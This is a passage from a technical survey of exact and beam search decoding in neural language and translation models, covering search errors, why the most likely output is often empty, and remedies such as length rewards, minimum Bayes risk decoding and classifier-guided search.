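A good starting bound saves work. Without one on this larger tree, the first complete output the program finds is the empty one, with probability 0.1. It then expands AA and AB as well before it reaches B, for five expansions instead of three. Three is the minimum for any exact search that can get information about the model only by running it. Such a search has to expand every prefix that is more likely than the best output, because any of them could have an almost certain continuation that leads to a more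 likely output.

### How many expansions an exact search needs

An output has only one prefix of each length, so different prefixes at the same depth are mutually exclusive and their likelihoods add up to at most 1. If N of them have a likelihood of at least g, then N × g cannot exceed 1, and N is at most 1/g. The search never expands a prefix that is less likely than its starting bound, and it expands nothing at the depth limit. That leaves d depths with at most 1/g expansions each:

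number of expansions ≤ d / g

The vocabulary size does not appear in this formula. In *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2024) illustrates the pruning rule with a bound of 1/5,000. At most 5,000 prefixes of any one length can have a probability of 1/5,000 or more, so a search to a depth of 20 tokens needs at most 100,000 expansions, even though the tree has about 10^90 paths.

The same count gives a beam width that is guaranteed to find the most likely sequence. If that sequence has probability p, each of its prefixes has probability at least p, and at most 1/p candidates at any depth are that likely. A beam with room for all of them cannot drop the sequence, provided that complete outputs keep competing for places in the beam as described earlier. In the toy tree, p is 0.36 and 1/p is about 2.8, so at most two candidates at any depth are that likely, and a width of 2 is enough.

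If a beam search of width 100 misses the most likely sequence (a search error), the model must give that sequence a probability below 1%.

De la Higuera and Oncina (2013) published this counting argument for a different class of models in *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine*. Their machines have a finite number of states, but several paths through the states can produce the same string, so the probability of a string is a sum over paths and the Viterbi algorithm may return the wrong string. Finding the most probable string is NP-hard, but their algorithm finds it in time polynomial in 1/p. On 464 randomly generated machines, the algorithm queued roughly 2/p prefixes. They discarded another 16 machines because the best string was so improbable that the queue became too large.

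They also prove that in a machine with n states, a string of probability p has at most (n + 1)²/p letters, so the search needs no depth limit. No such formula exists for the idealised recurrent networks of Chen and colleagues, as the previous section explained. Stahlberg and Byrne also set no depth limit, but they claim only that their search often finishes in practice.

A running time polynomial in 1/p is consistent with the hardness proofs, because p can be exponentially small. In Pachet and Roy's reduction from satisfiability, the best output for a satisfiable formula with m variables has likelihood p = 1/2^m, so 1/p doubles with each additional variable.

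In a trained model, p depends on how predictable the text is. If the most likely sequence has 20 tokens whose probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8, its probability p is about 1.2%, and at most 86 prefixes at any depth can be as likely as the full sequence. If the mean is 0.5, the limit rises to about a million. In both cases p shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, so the search would soon become too slow if the only bound came from the output's probability.

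Translation models have another source of bounds, the empty output. A single run of the model gives its probability, which hardly depends on sentence length and averaged about 1 in 10,000 in the Chinese-English model that Yoshida tested. With this bound, the maximum number of expansions grows only in proportion to depth. For 40 tokens it is 400,000, which is slow but feasible. The high probability of the empty output is a fault in the model, but it partly explains why researchers could search these trees exactly.

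### Search errors in English-German translation

Stahlberg and Byrne ran their search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English-German news test set. The model was a Transformer, the type of network most current language models use. It was the smaller "base" size and was trained only to translate. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences overlap with those in a human reference translation.

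| Search | Search errors | Empty outputs | Length relative to reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely sequence was the end token alone, so exact search returned an empty translation. This lowered BLEU from 30.3 to 2.1. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most likely output was almost always empty.

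Widening the beam from 10 to 100 made the search take ten times as long but lowered the error rate only from 57.7% to 53.6%. The main obstacle is the first step, where the empty output competes with one-token prefixes. Each further token lowers a prefix's likelihood, so a sensible translation may end up less likely than the empty output. But its first word alone is far more likely, so the beam fills up with first words and drops the end token.

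Most of the search errors therefore occur on sentences whose best output is empty. Beam search of width 10 never returned an empty output, so it made an error on all of these sentences, which were 51.8% of the total. Its remaining errors, on 5.9% of all sentences, fell among the other 48.2%, so it missed a non-empty best output about one time in eight. By the same calculation, greedy decoding missed 45% of the non-empty best outputs. Beam search thus finds the best output much more often on these sentences than its overall error rate suggests, although they also tend to be shorter.

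Decoders could avoid the search errors on empty outputs with almost no extra computation. Yoshida points out that every run of the model already gives the probability of the end token, so a decoder could treat each prefix it visits as a possible complete output and keep the most likely one. Even greedy decoding would then return the empty output whenever it is the most likely sequence. Developers leave this out because they do not want empty outputs, which suggests that they use beam search for something other than the traditional objective of finding the most likely sequence. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that translation with these models "requires just the right amount of beam search errors", and call this highly unsatisfactory.

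The result held for more than one architecture. On the same test set, they also tried a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a larger Transformer from their entry to a translation competition.

| Model | Best output empty | Search errors, width 10 | BLEU, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |
| Convolutional | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
| Transformer, base | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |
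| Transformer, large | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |

The large Transformer had the highest BLEU score and about half as many empty outputs as the base model, but its most probable output was still empty for a quarter of the inputs.

### Constraints on length

An obvious remedy is to exclude outputs that are too short. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the exact search with a minimum length of a quarter of the source sentence. The highest-scoring outputs were no longer empty, but many were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the minimum had removed only the most extreme case of a general bias towards short outputs.

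This search was also much slower, because excluding the empty output lowers the search's bound and makes 1/g larger. Sentences that took more than a day on one processor were abandoned, so the minimum-length results cover 73.0% of the test set and the other length experiments only 48.3%. The sentences in that 48.3% are easier than average: beam search of width 10 scores 37.0 BLEU on them against 30.3 on the full set, and unconstrained exact search scores 27.2 instead of 2.1. The scores below can therefore be compared with one another but not with scores for the whole test set.

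In one experiment, exact search was restricted to outputs of the same length as beam search's. Both scored 37.0 BLEU, so with the length fixed this way, finding more likely outputs did not improve quality by this measure. Restricting exact search to the length of the reference translation instead raised its score to 37.9, but a working system has no reference to take the length from.

They also tested length normalisation, dividing each output's log-likelihood by its length. The simple pruning rule fails here because an additional token can raise the average. They therefore used a separate bound for each length. Suppose beam search has found an output of 10 tokens with a log-likelihood of −10, an average of −1 per token. To beat it, an output of 5 tokens needs a log-likelihood above −5, but one of 15 tokens needs only to be above −15. The search can cut a prefix only if its log-likelihood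 is below the bounds for all the lengths it could still reach, so allowing longer outputs makes pruning less effective. They limited outputs to about 1.2 times the length of the source.

| Search | BLEU without normalisation | BLEU with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam, width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

With normalisation, exact search produces output of the right length and recovers most of the lost quality, but it still scores 0.6 points below a plain beam search of width 10. On this evidence, an exact search for the best normalised score would gain almost nothing over an approximate one.

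Yoshida later searched for the most likely translation of a given length. For a Chinese headline about bombings in Thailand, the most likely output overall was empty, with a log-likelihood of −7.91. The best output of exactly 4 tokens was "Four people died", at −9.22, and the best of 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. In a random sample of ten longer sentences whose best output was empty, the best 12-token output was grammatical in eight cases, though usually too short to convey everything in the source. The search could not go beyond 12 tokens because it can discard a prefix only when that prefix is less likely than a complete sentence of the required length, and prefixes of a few tokens rarely are. It is therefore unclear whether exact search would produce good translations of long sentences at their natural length.

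### Grammar correction and word inflection

Translation allows many good answers, and a model that spreads its probability over all of them cannot give much to any one. If this makes the tree hard to search, exact search should be easier on tasks with fewer acceptable outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar tested this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) by comparing translation with grammar correction, in which a model corrects the mistakes in a sentence. They trained Transformers of the same design, with 121 million parameters, for both tasks. The translation models covered English-German, German-English, Finnish-English and Lithuanian-English.

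To measure how many answers a sentence allows, the paper uses test sets with several reference outputs for each input. Its uncertainty score is the average number of edits needed to turn one reference into another, divided by the average reference length. For example, two ten-token references that differ by four edits score 0.4. The scores were much higher for translation than for grammar correction at every sentence length.

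The two tasks differed just as clearly in how many node expansions exact search needed. With a budget of 1,000 expansions, it finished for about half of the translation sentences and nearly all the grammar-correction sentences. Some translation sentences took around 100,000 expansions and a few from Lithuanian took more, but no sentence in either task needed a million.

In grammar correction, beam search always found the most likely sequence at widths above 10. In translation, even a beam of width 500 missed it for more than 20% of the sentences in every language pair. By the 1/p argument, the most likely sequence for each of those sentences has a probability below 0.2%.

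In grammar correction, the best output had an average probability of 40%. When an output has that probability, at most two prefixes at any depth can be as likely, so a search that starts from it needs no more than about 2d expansions. For around three quarters of the sentences in one of the two correction test sets, the outputs from a beam of width 10 accounted for more than half of the total probability. In translation, even 1,000 outputs reached half of the total for only a tiny fraction of the sentences.

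Stahlberg and colleagues also extended the exact search to find the n most likely outputs. The program keeps the n best complete outputs so far and prunes using the likelihood of the least likely one. Because this bound is lower than the likelihood of the single best output, the search prunes less and takes more work. Within a million expansions, it found the 100 best outputs for all the corrections and for about 90% of the German-English sentences. Beam search was much better at finding likely outputs as a group than at finding the single best one. For every test set except Finnish-English, the total probability of its 100 best outputs was within 0.001 of the total for the true best 100. Missing the most likely sequence barely lowers the total when that sequence has a probability of one in several thousand.

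Within a task, the link between uncertainty and search effort is weaker. The rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the number of expansions was only 0.19 for English-German translation, and 0.20 and 0.18 for the two correction test sets. Sentence length also affects the number of expansions, and two or more references are only a rough guide to how many answers are acceptable. The uncertainty score correlated more strongly with the total probability of the 100 best outputs, at −0.53 for translation, so ambiguous sentences tend to have flatter distributions.

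Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, had already tested models in 90 languages on a task with even less ambiguity. Given a word and a grammatical description, the model must spell the correct form, as when the German "Bruder" (brother) becomes "Brüder" in the genitive plural. The tokens are single characters, and almost always only one answer is right.

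Their exact search used Dijkstra's algorithm, which always expands the most likely open prefix. The first complete output to reach the front of the queue is the most likely sequence, because everything behind it is less likely and extending a prefix can only lower its likelihood. The algorithm never expands a prefix that is less likely than the best output, so it needs no starting bound to be efficient. But it has to store all the open prefixes, while depth-first search stores only the current path. A known output can reduce the memory needed, since the program can drop any prefix less likely than that output.

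For a Transformer, greedy decoding missed the most likely form in under 1% of cases, and beam search of width 10 never missed it. The most likely form had an average log-likelihood of −0.617, or a probability of about 54%, and the empty output was never the most likely. Exact search barely improved accuracy, from 90.34% with greedy decoding to 90.37%. For comparison, Forster and colleagues ran a German-English translation model, which had high error rates like those in the 2019 experiment.

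| Task and study | Greedy | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German translation, Stahlberg and Byrne | 73.6% | 57.7% | 53.6% | – |
| German-English translation, Forster and colleagues | 63.1% | 46.1% | 44.3% | – |
| Four translation pairs, Stahlberg and colleagues | – | – | – | over 20% |
| Grammar correction, Stahlberg and colleagues | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| Word inflection, Forster and colleagues | under 1% | 0% | 0% | – |

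Besides ambiguity, inflection differs from translation in that its outputs are short, its vocabulary is small, and its models may have all the training data they need. The amount of training data seems to matter. Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of a hidden Markov model, and for languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, its highest-scoring output was empty in 8.65% of cases. For Zarma, a West African language with 56 training examples, it was empty in 81.25% of cases. They leave open whether ambiguity or a shortage of data explains the results in translation.

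### Exact searches since then

All these experiments used small models trained for a single task, and the systems were weaker than the best of the time. The English-German model of Stahlberg and colleagues scored 39.6 BLEU, while one of the best entries in the competition whose test set they used scored 44.9. The percentages were measured on translation models from around 2020, and researchers have since found that these figures vary a good deal with the training method.

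Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, ran exact searches for the ten most likely translations on three standard benchmarks. With an English-German Transformer, the most likely output was empty for 64.7% of sentences. Changes to the training reduced this share considerably. For example, adding machine translations of the source sentences to the training data reduced it to 0.93%. But the ranking of the ten translations by likelihood still agreed with an automatic measure of quality hardly better than a random ranking would.

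In one of the German examples, the model's most probable output is empty, with a log-likelihood of −9.04, or about 1 in 8,400. The next is a fluent sentence about two lights that are very close together, at −10.13, or about 1 in 25,000. An exact search therefore returns the empty output, but both outputs are so improbable that an ordinary sample from the model would almost never match either.

They also report that beam search took 453 seconds on 100 sentences and the original depth-first program took 8,064 seconds, about 18 times as long. The exact search averaged 2,770 expansions, evidently per sentence, since a total of 2,770 would mean that each run of the model took about three seconds. That average is well below the d/g limit for an output as improbable as 1 in 8,400. Their own program finds the five best outputs in roughly the time the original takes to find one. It tries the most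 probable tokens first, runs the model on several prefixes at once and starts from the bounds that a wide beam search supplies. Even so, finding the ten best outputs for a standard test set took about a day on eight graphics processors.

Exact search can also be run on a smaller tree. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) describes an exact search that keeps, at each step, only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the end token is removed at the root, the search cannot return the empty output. The search returns the most likely sequence in the reduced tree, whereas the traditional objective is the most likely sequence in the full tree.

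Yoshida repeated the 2019 experiment with a publicly available Chinese-English model and found that the best output was empty for 57.7% of 2,002 sentences, close to the original 51.8%. He then applied the same search to general language models, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters.

For larger models, researchers still use approximate search to look for likely text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses beam search to find passages that language models have memorised from their training data. In one example, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model continues the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, with each step restricted to the 40 most probable tokens. The greedy continuation has a probability of 14.8%, compared with 14.3% for the exact text of the novel.

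The 1/p argument also applies here. The most likely continuation of the given length has a probability of at least 14.8%, so at most six prefixes at any depth can be as likely, and a beam search with the width of 20 that Cooper and colleagues recommend is guaranteed to find it. This guarantee soon becomes less useful for less predictable text. A search that started from one of the 40-token GPT-2 summaries described earlier, with their average likelihood of about one in two billion, could need up to 7 × 10^10 expansions.

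## Exact search in language models, and why the most likely output is often empty

The estimate of 7 × 10^10 expansions assumes that the search has no better bound than the probability of the 40-token summary. As in translation, the empty output can provide a much better one, which makes exact search feasible even on fairly large models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on LLaMA, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that the most likely response to an instruction was usually empty.

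### The most likely outputs of five models

LLaMA is a base model, trained only to continue text. Yoshida and colleagues also searched Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned (trained further) on instructions and answers. All three received the same 1,000 instructions from a public collection, each shorter than 256 tokens. The fourth model, a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, had to continue a four-sentence story with one more sentence. The fifth model was the Chinese-English translation model described earlier.

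Memory was an obstacle with the larger models. A Transformer stores vectors for every token it has read, so a search that kept a full set at each node of its current path would need memory proportional to the square of the depth. Some of the LLaMA searches went hundreds of tokens deep, so the program stored only the newest token's vectors at each node and rebuilt the full set if it returned to explore a second branch.

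| Model | Most likely output empty | Typical probability of the empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, Chinese-English | 57.7% | 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

LLaMA typically gives the empty output a probability of about 1 in 9,000, yet for most instructions no other single output is as likely. Fine-tuning reduced the problem considerably in Alpaca and Guanaco, which makes sense because their fine-tuning examples always contain a full answer. Of the five models, the story model gives the empty output the highest probability, but its most likely output is empty less often than the translation model's. Its endings are single short sentences, so a particular wording can more easily reach a probability of one in a thousand.

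In the translation and story models, emptiness seems to be the only serious fault, but the LLaMA models have others. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's most likely output was a tag meaning "no output". Guanaco's was sometimes a phrase copied from the instruction, and LLaMA's often repeated the instruction. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that when Yoshida blocked the empty output and searched LLaMA again, 17.2% of the most likely outputs were a stray piece of typesetting code, "\end{code}".

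No one appears to have published an exact search on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The rates in the table can't be assumed to hold for those models, since fine-tuning alone lowered the same base model's rate from 70.7% to 16.0% in one case and to 7.7% in the other.

### Open-ended instructions

When Alpaca is asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its most likely output is the start of the preamble, at 151 tokens. When it is asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its most likely output is empty, even though a good paragraph could be much shorter than 151 tokens.

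The difference is in how predictable each token is. If the empty output has its typical probability of 1.8 in 100,000, a 151-token output beats it only if its tokens have an average probability (geometric mean) above 93%. A model that has memorized a famous text can give its tokens probabilities that high. A 50-token paragraph praising a university needs an average of only 80%, but there are so many ways to write one that no single wording is likely to reach it.

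To test this more broadly, Yoshida drew five samples for each instruction and averaged their log-probabilities, a rough measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty modes only when the samples were improbable, meaning that many answers were possible. LLaMA also had empty modes for some questions with few possible answers. That may not be a mistake, because LLaMA was trained on web pages, and a web page can end after a question.

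For the same reason, the most likely translation is empty more often for longer source sentences. The probability of the best full translation falls with length much faster than the probability of the empty output.

### Errors in the model

One group of explanations attributes the problem to the model. A model that predicts one token at a time must divide all of a prefix's probability among its continuations, so if a bad prefix gets too much, later steps cannot reduce the total. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, call this label bias and illustrate it with a model that reads and translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word. After reading only "un", the model cannot determine whether the English needs "a" or "an". Suppose it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The 0.6 is then split equally among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird",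 while "autogyro" gets the full 0.4 from "an". The strangest translation, "an autogyro", is therefore the most probable, at 0.4 compared with 0.2 for each of the others.

An early end token is an extreme version of "an", because all the probability the model gives it stays with a single output. In one of their examples, about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation has a log-likelihood of −10.1 and ranks 622nd among the candidates for the first position. The correct translation's log-likelihood falls below that by the third step. To avoid this, the model would have to estimate at the root how much probability the whole sentence will lose. Their Russian-English outputs were empty 37.3% of the time with a beam width of 1,000.

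Their remedy adds a constant reward to the score for every token:

adjusted score = log-likelihood + γ × number of tokens

They tuned γ on a small set of translations. At width 1,000, this raised the average output length from 0.31 to 1.02 times the reference length. The reward compensates for the bias towards short outputs, but its success gives little evidence about what causes that bias.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to the diagnosis. Label bias in the strict sense arises when a model has to commit to outputs before it has seen all of its input, as in the helicopter example. A standard translation model reads the whole source sentence before producing any output, so its design allows it to give the empty output a negligible probability. Murray and Chiang acknowledge the difference, but they expect such models to score prefixes inaccurately anyway,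 especially when training data is scarce.

Training doesn't remove the error. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) deleted every pair with an empty side from their training data, but about half of the German-English outputs were still empty at a beam width of 512. They identified two causes of the empty outputs.

The smaller one is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the correct token a probability of 0.9 rather than 1 and to spread the rest over the vocabulary. Without smoothing, a reference translation had an average log-probability of −0.40 per token, so a 20-token sentence scored about −8.0, higher than the empty output at −8.94. With smoothing, the average was −0.51, so the same sentence scored −10.2, lower than the empty output at −9.41. But turning smoothing off reduced the share of empty outputs only from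 52.5% to 43.0%.

The larger cause is that sentences of every length end with the same token. The model must assign this token a very high probability at some positions and a very low one at others, so it still gives the token a little probability at positions where it never occurred in training, including the first. Shi and colleagues gave each output length its own end token, so that an empty output required a token that never occurred in training. For German-English, the average log-probability of the empty output fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

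They decoded only 200 sentences per language pair and used beam search, so these are not exact counts of empty modes. But at −30.7, the empty output would score lower than almost any sensible sentence of ordinary length, so an exact search would be unlikely to reverse the result. The remaining outputs were still only 0.74 times as long as the references, so separate end tokens removed the empty translation but only part of the bias towards short ones.

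### Probability spread over many outputs

Eikema and Aziz think that critics of these models are wrong to focus on the most likely output. Even in a perfectly accurate distribution, the most likely outcome can be unlike almost everything that occurs. *Making the Most of your Model* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 tosses, the number of heads is between 50 and 70 with a probability of about 97%, because there are far more sequences with a mix of heads and tails. Yet the most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Information theorists call the outcomes that make up nearly all of the probability the typical set, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) places ordinary human text in this set. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at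 every step, a random draw of 20 tokens matches the greedy output about once in 8.6 million attempts.

Eikema and Aziz trained translation models between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and drew 1,000 samples per sentence to examine the models' overall distribution over translations. On the German test sets, the distinct translations in those samples together accounted for only 7% to 9% of the total probability. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had much less training data, they accounted for less than 1%. For 46.7% of the English-German sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

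The samples included the beam search output for fewer than half of the German test sentences and at most 8.4% of the others. Depending on the model, between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences had at least one empty sample, but those sentences averaged only 1.2 empty samples per 1,000. On sentences held back from the training data, the samples were about as long as the human translations, whereas beam search outputs were usually shorter. A model whose most likely output is empty may therefore have learned the lengths of translations quite well.

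From this they conclude that the mode has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary". A tiny error can then change which output is most likely. If the best translation has a probability of 1 in 25,000, an error of 1 in 10,000 is enough. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes the account in these terms. But a low probability doesn't by itself make an output bad. The sentence about the bombing of the Thai tourist zone, quoted earlier, has a probability of about 1 in 15,000 and is a good translation. The account therefore still needs a reason why a bad output ranks above the many good ones.

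### Rare noise in the training data

Yoshida and colleagues argue that this could happen without any model error. Suppose an input has N good outputs, all equally likely, but a fraction e of the training examples has a bad output instead, drawn evenly from M possibilities. A model that learns this mixture perfectly gives

- each good output a probability of (1 − e)/N
- each bad output a probability of e/M

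A bad output is the most likely one when e/M is greater than (1 − e)/N, which rearranges to

e > M / (M + N)

If there are ten possible bad outputs, the mode for a simple sentence with 20 good translations is a good translation as long as e is below 10/30, so up to a third of the data could be noise. A scientific abstract might have 2^100 good versions, which lowers the threshold to about 7.9 × 10^−30. If one example in a trillion is noise, a perfect model of such abstracts has a bad mode, even though sampling from it gives a bad output only once in a trillion draws on average.

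The noise is a problem for exact search because the same bad outputs recur in it. If the probability e were split among a trillion different bad outputs, each would be much less likely to outrank the good outputs than if e were split among ten.

Real training data does contain this kind of noise. In Europarl, a widely used collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament, 0.39% of the 1.9 million German-English pairs have German text and no English, according to *Making the Most of your Model*. One of these German sentences is 884 characters long. At that rate, about 256 equally good translations are enough to make the empty one the most likely output, and a sentence with eight independent choices between two wordings has that many. The tag that was Alpaca's most likely output for 46 instructions occurs 28 times in its 52,000 training examples, or about once in 1,900.

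Copying has the same effect. If 1% of the training translations repeat the source, a perfect model gives the copy a higher probability than any single translation whenever there are more than 99 equally likely translations. In a 2018 experiment that the thesis cites, Myle Ott and colleagues added copies at this rate, and translations found with a beam of width 20 scored 3.3 BLEU points lower.

Shi and colleagues still got empty outputs after removing all the empty translations from the training data, which is a difficulty for this explanation. The thesis concedes that a model trained on such data is wrong to give the empty output any probability, but suggests that the error may be a reasonable generalisation. Europarl also contains truncated translations, such as a German sentence meaning "And the lyrics continue" translated as "And". A reader who had seen a number of these would not bet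 $1,000 against $1 that an empty translation never occurs.

Another result in Shi and colleagues' paper fits both accounts. They removed English-German pairs whose target length was unusual for the length of the source. A moderate filter reduced empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and a stricter one to 1%. They take this as evidence that uncertainty about length causes the end token's probability to leak, but these filters would also remove many truncated translations.

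The story model is a clearer case of model error. Its training stories are clean, and Yoshida attributes its empty endings to fine-tuning that did not fully replace what GPT-2 had learned in pretraining about when a text ends.

In the position paper *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) considers all the existing explanations incomplete. A model must handle inputs it has never seen, and Eikema argues that this need to generalise makes it spread its probability so widely. Eikema also notes that models for more constrained tasks can have adequate modes, which agrees with the results of the exact searches on grammar correction and word inflection.

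The explanations are more compatible than their authors' disagreements suggest. When many good outputs share the probability, even the best one gets little. An empty output then needs only a little probability to overtake it, which can come from a shared end token or from noise. The experiment with separate end tokens is the best evidence for a specific cause in translation. The noise argument matters more for the future, because it implies that fitting the same data better would not necessarily remove the problem.

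Noise can also make samples bad while leaving the mode clean. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelt. A perfect model of this collection produces ten misspellings per story on average, and the chance of a sample with none is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. (The paper gives 10^−100, which is the chance that every word is misspelt.) But each clean story is at least nine times as likely as any version of it with one error, so the most likely output has no misspellings. Practical samplers reduce such noise by excluding improbable tokens or making them rarer.

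### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If the mode is a poor summary of the distribution, a decoder can turn to minimum Bayes risk decoding, the alternative to MAP decoding mentioned earlier. In practice it works with samples:

1. Draw S outputs from the model.
2. Compare each of them with all S samples, using some measure of similarity.
3. Return the one with the highest average.

Suppose five samples consist of four different wordings of a translation and one empty output. Each occurs once, so frequency doesn't favor any of them. If similarity is 1 between identical texts, 0.6 between two different wordings, and 0 between a wording and the empty output, each wording's average similarity to the five samples, including itself, is (1 + 3 × 0.6 + 0)/5 = 0.56. The empty output's average is only 0.2, so a wording is chosen instead.

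Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples per sentence, which takes 900 comparisons. They used METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference translation, both to compare samples and to score the results. The last column of the table shows the score a decoder would get if it always chose the sample closest to the human reference.

| Test set | Beam search | One sample | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 samples |
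|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 34.9 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German-English | 39.4 | 26.6 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English-Nepali | 31.3 | 30.6 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali-English | 17.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English-Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala-English | 18.4 | 13.7 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding was much better than a single sample, but it beat beam search only for translation into Nepali and Sinhala. The paper says that it consistently did better for these two languages, which is true on average but not for either direction into English. Using the same measure to choose translations and to score them probably also inflates the method's scores. The last column is more encouraging, since 30 samples nearly always contained enough good translations to beat beam search if the decoder could recognise them.

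Later work reports better results for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe reliable gains of several points on a wide variety of tasks, though each output takes more computation. They also show that several newer decoding methods are special cases of MBR under other names. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) applies the method to models that follow instructions. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* recommends it for avoiding the empty outputs, repeated phrases and copied inputs that a search for likely text can produce.

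The method can only choose among the samples it has. In the example of the misspelt stories, all the candidates would contain about ten errors, so the chosen one would too. The method protects against a rare bad output but does little about a fault that nearly all samples share.

### Searching under a condition

Yoshida and colleagues propose excluding bad outputs by searching for the most likely output that has a required property, such as a certain length. This search should find a good output if the noise explanation is right, but if likely outputs are bad in general, excluding the empty one should only lead to repetition or nonsense.

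Exact search can determine how length affects the most likely output, at least up to 12 tokens, where the search began to require too much computation. In one story, Sarah loves the night sky and gets a telescope from her father. The most likely ending is empty, with a log-likelihood of −7.79. The most likely seven-token ending is "Sarah loved her new telescope", at −8.59, which is exactly what the human author wrote. The empty ending is only 2.2 times as likely. In a random selection of 30 of the story model's most likely outputs of a given length, all were grammatical and relevant.

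The Chinese-English outputs also improved as the required length increased. On sentences with references of up to 20 tokens, the most likely outputs of any length scored 27.7 on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. The most likely outputs of exactly 12 tokens scored 47.9, although many were too short to cover the whole source.

For longer outputs, the paper turns to beam search with a classifier. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a prefix given that the finished output will have property a is

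P(prefix | a) = P(prefix) × P(a | prefix) / P(a)

P(a) is the same for every prefix, so the decoder can ignore it and rank prefixes by

log P(prefix) + log P(a | prefix)

A small network, trained on the model's own samples, estimates the second term. This estimate substitutes for part of the information that the search lacks at the root, because a prefix now scores well only if it is likely to end properly.

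The baseline was a plain beam search forced to stop at exactly the required length. It tended to reach that length in the middle of a sentence, as in "Andrada said, 'It's not going to". One output of the classifier-guided search at the required length was "It does not help improve the situation." With the length set to that of the reference translation and a beam width of 5, the guided search found the more likely output for 62.5% of sentences and plain search for 26.4%. BLEURT rose from 59.9 to 63.9, while BLEU barely changed (17.3 against 17.4). A translation system in actual use would have to predict the length, since it would have no reference translation.

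The test on LLaMA used quality as the required property, because blocking empty outputs had only led to other faults. A separate scoring model labelled LLaMA's responses to 14,000 instructions as good or bad, and the classifier learned to predict the label from a prefix. On 248 new instructions, human raters preferred the guided output in 55.0% of cases and ordinary beam search in 30.5%, with ties in the rest. Guidance also helped when ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer. In those cases, the scoring model preferred the guided answer 59.9% of the time and the ordinary one 19%.

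This is weaker evidence about the mode than the length experiments provide. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have steered LLaMA towards better writing as well as away from degenerate text, because the scoring model rewards good answers in general. They also used a compressed version of LLaMA and compared the method only with beam search, so their results don't show whether it would beat ordinary sampling.

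## Comparisons of approximate search methods in translation and summarisation

Working systems almost always use approximate search, so most experiments compare approximate methods. They measure how likely the outputs are, how many node expansions the search needed, and how good the text is, usually by its overlap with a human reference. A method can improve on one measure and get worse on another. For example, widening the beam past a certain point in translation gives more likely but lower-quality outputs.

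### Beam width and quality in translation

Before neural translation, systems assembled sentences from a table of phrases and used beam widths of 100 to 500. Wider beams generally improved their translations, with diminishing returns. Neural systems have used much narrower beams, with a width of 3 in Google's 2016 system and 5 in Facebook's 2017 system. Many researchers found that neural translations got worse at widths above 5 or 10, an effect that became known as the beam search curse.

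The best beam width varies widely between language pairs. In the University of Edinburgh's systems for a 2016 competition, BLEU peaked at a width of 4 for Czech-English and at around 30 for English-Romanian. BLEU fell beyond the peak in almost all of the eight language pairs, mainly because wider beams returned more of the overly short translations discussed in the previous section.

The likelihood of the outputs rises with the width on average, but a wider beam can return a less likely output for a particular sentence. Here is a variation on the toy tree, with outputs of up to three tokens:

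- At the root, A has probability 0.5, B has 0.4 and the end token 0.1.
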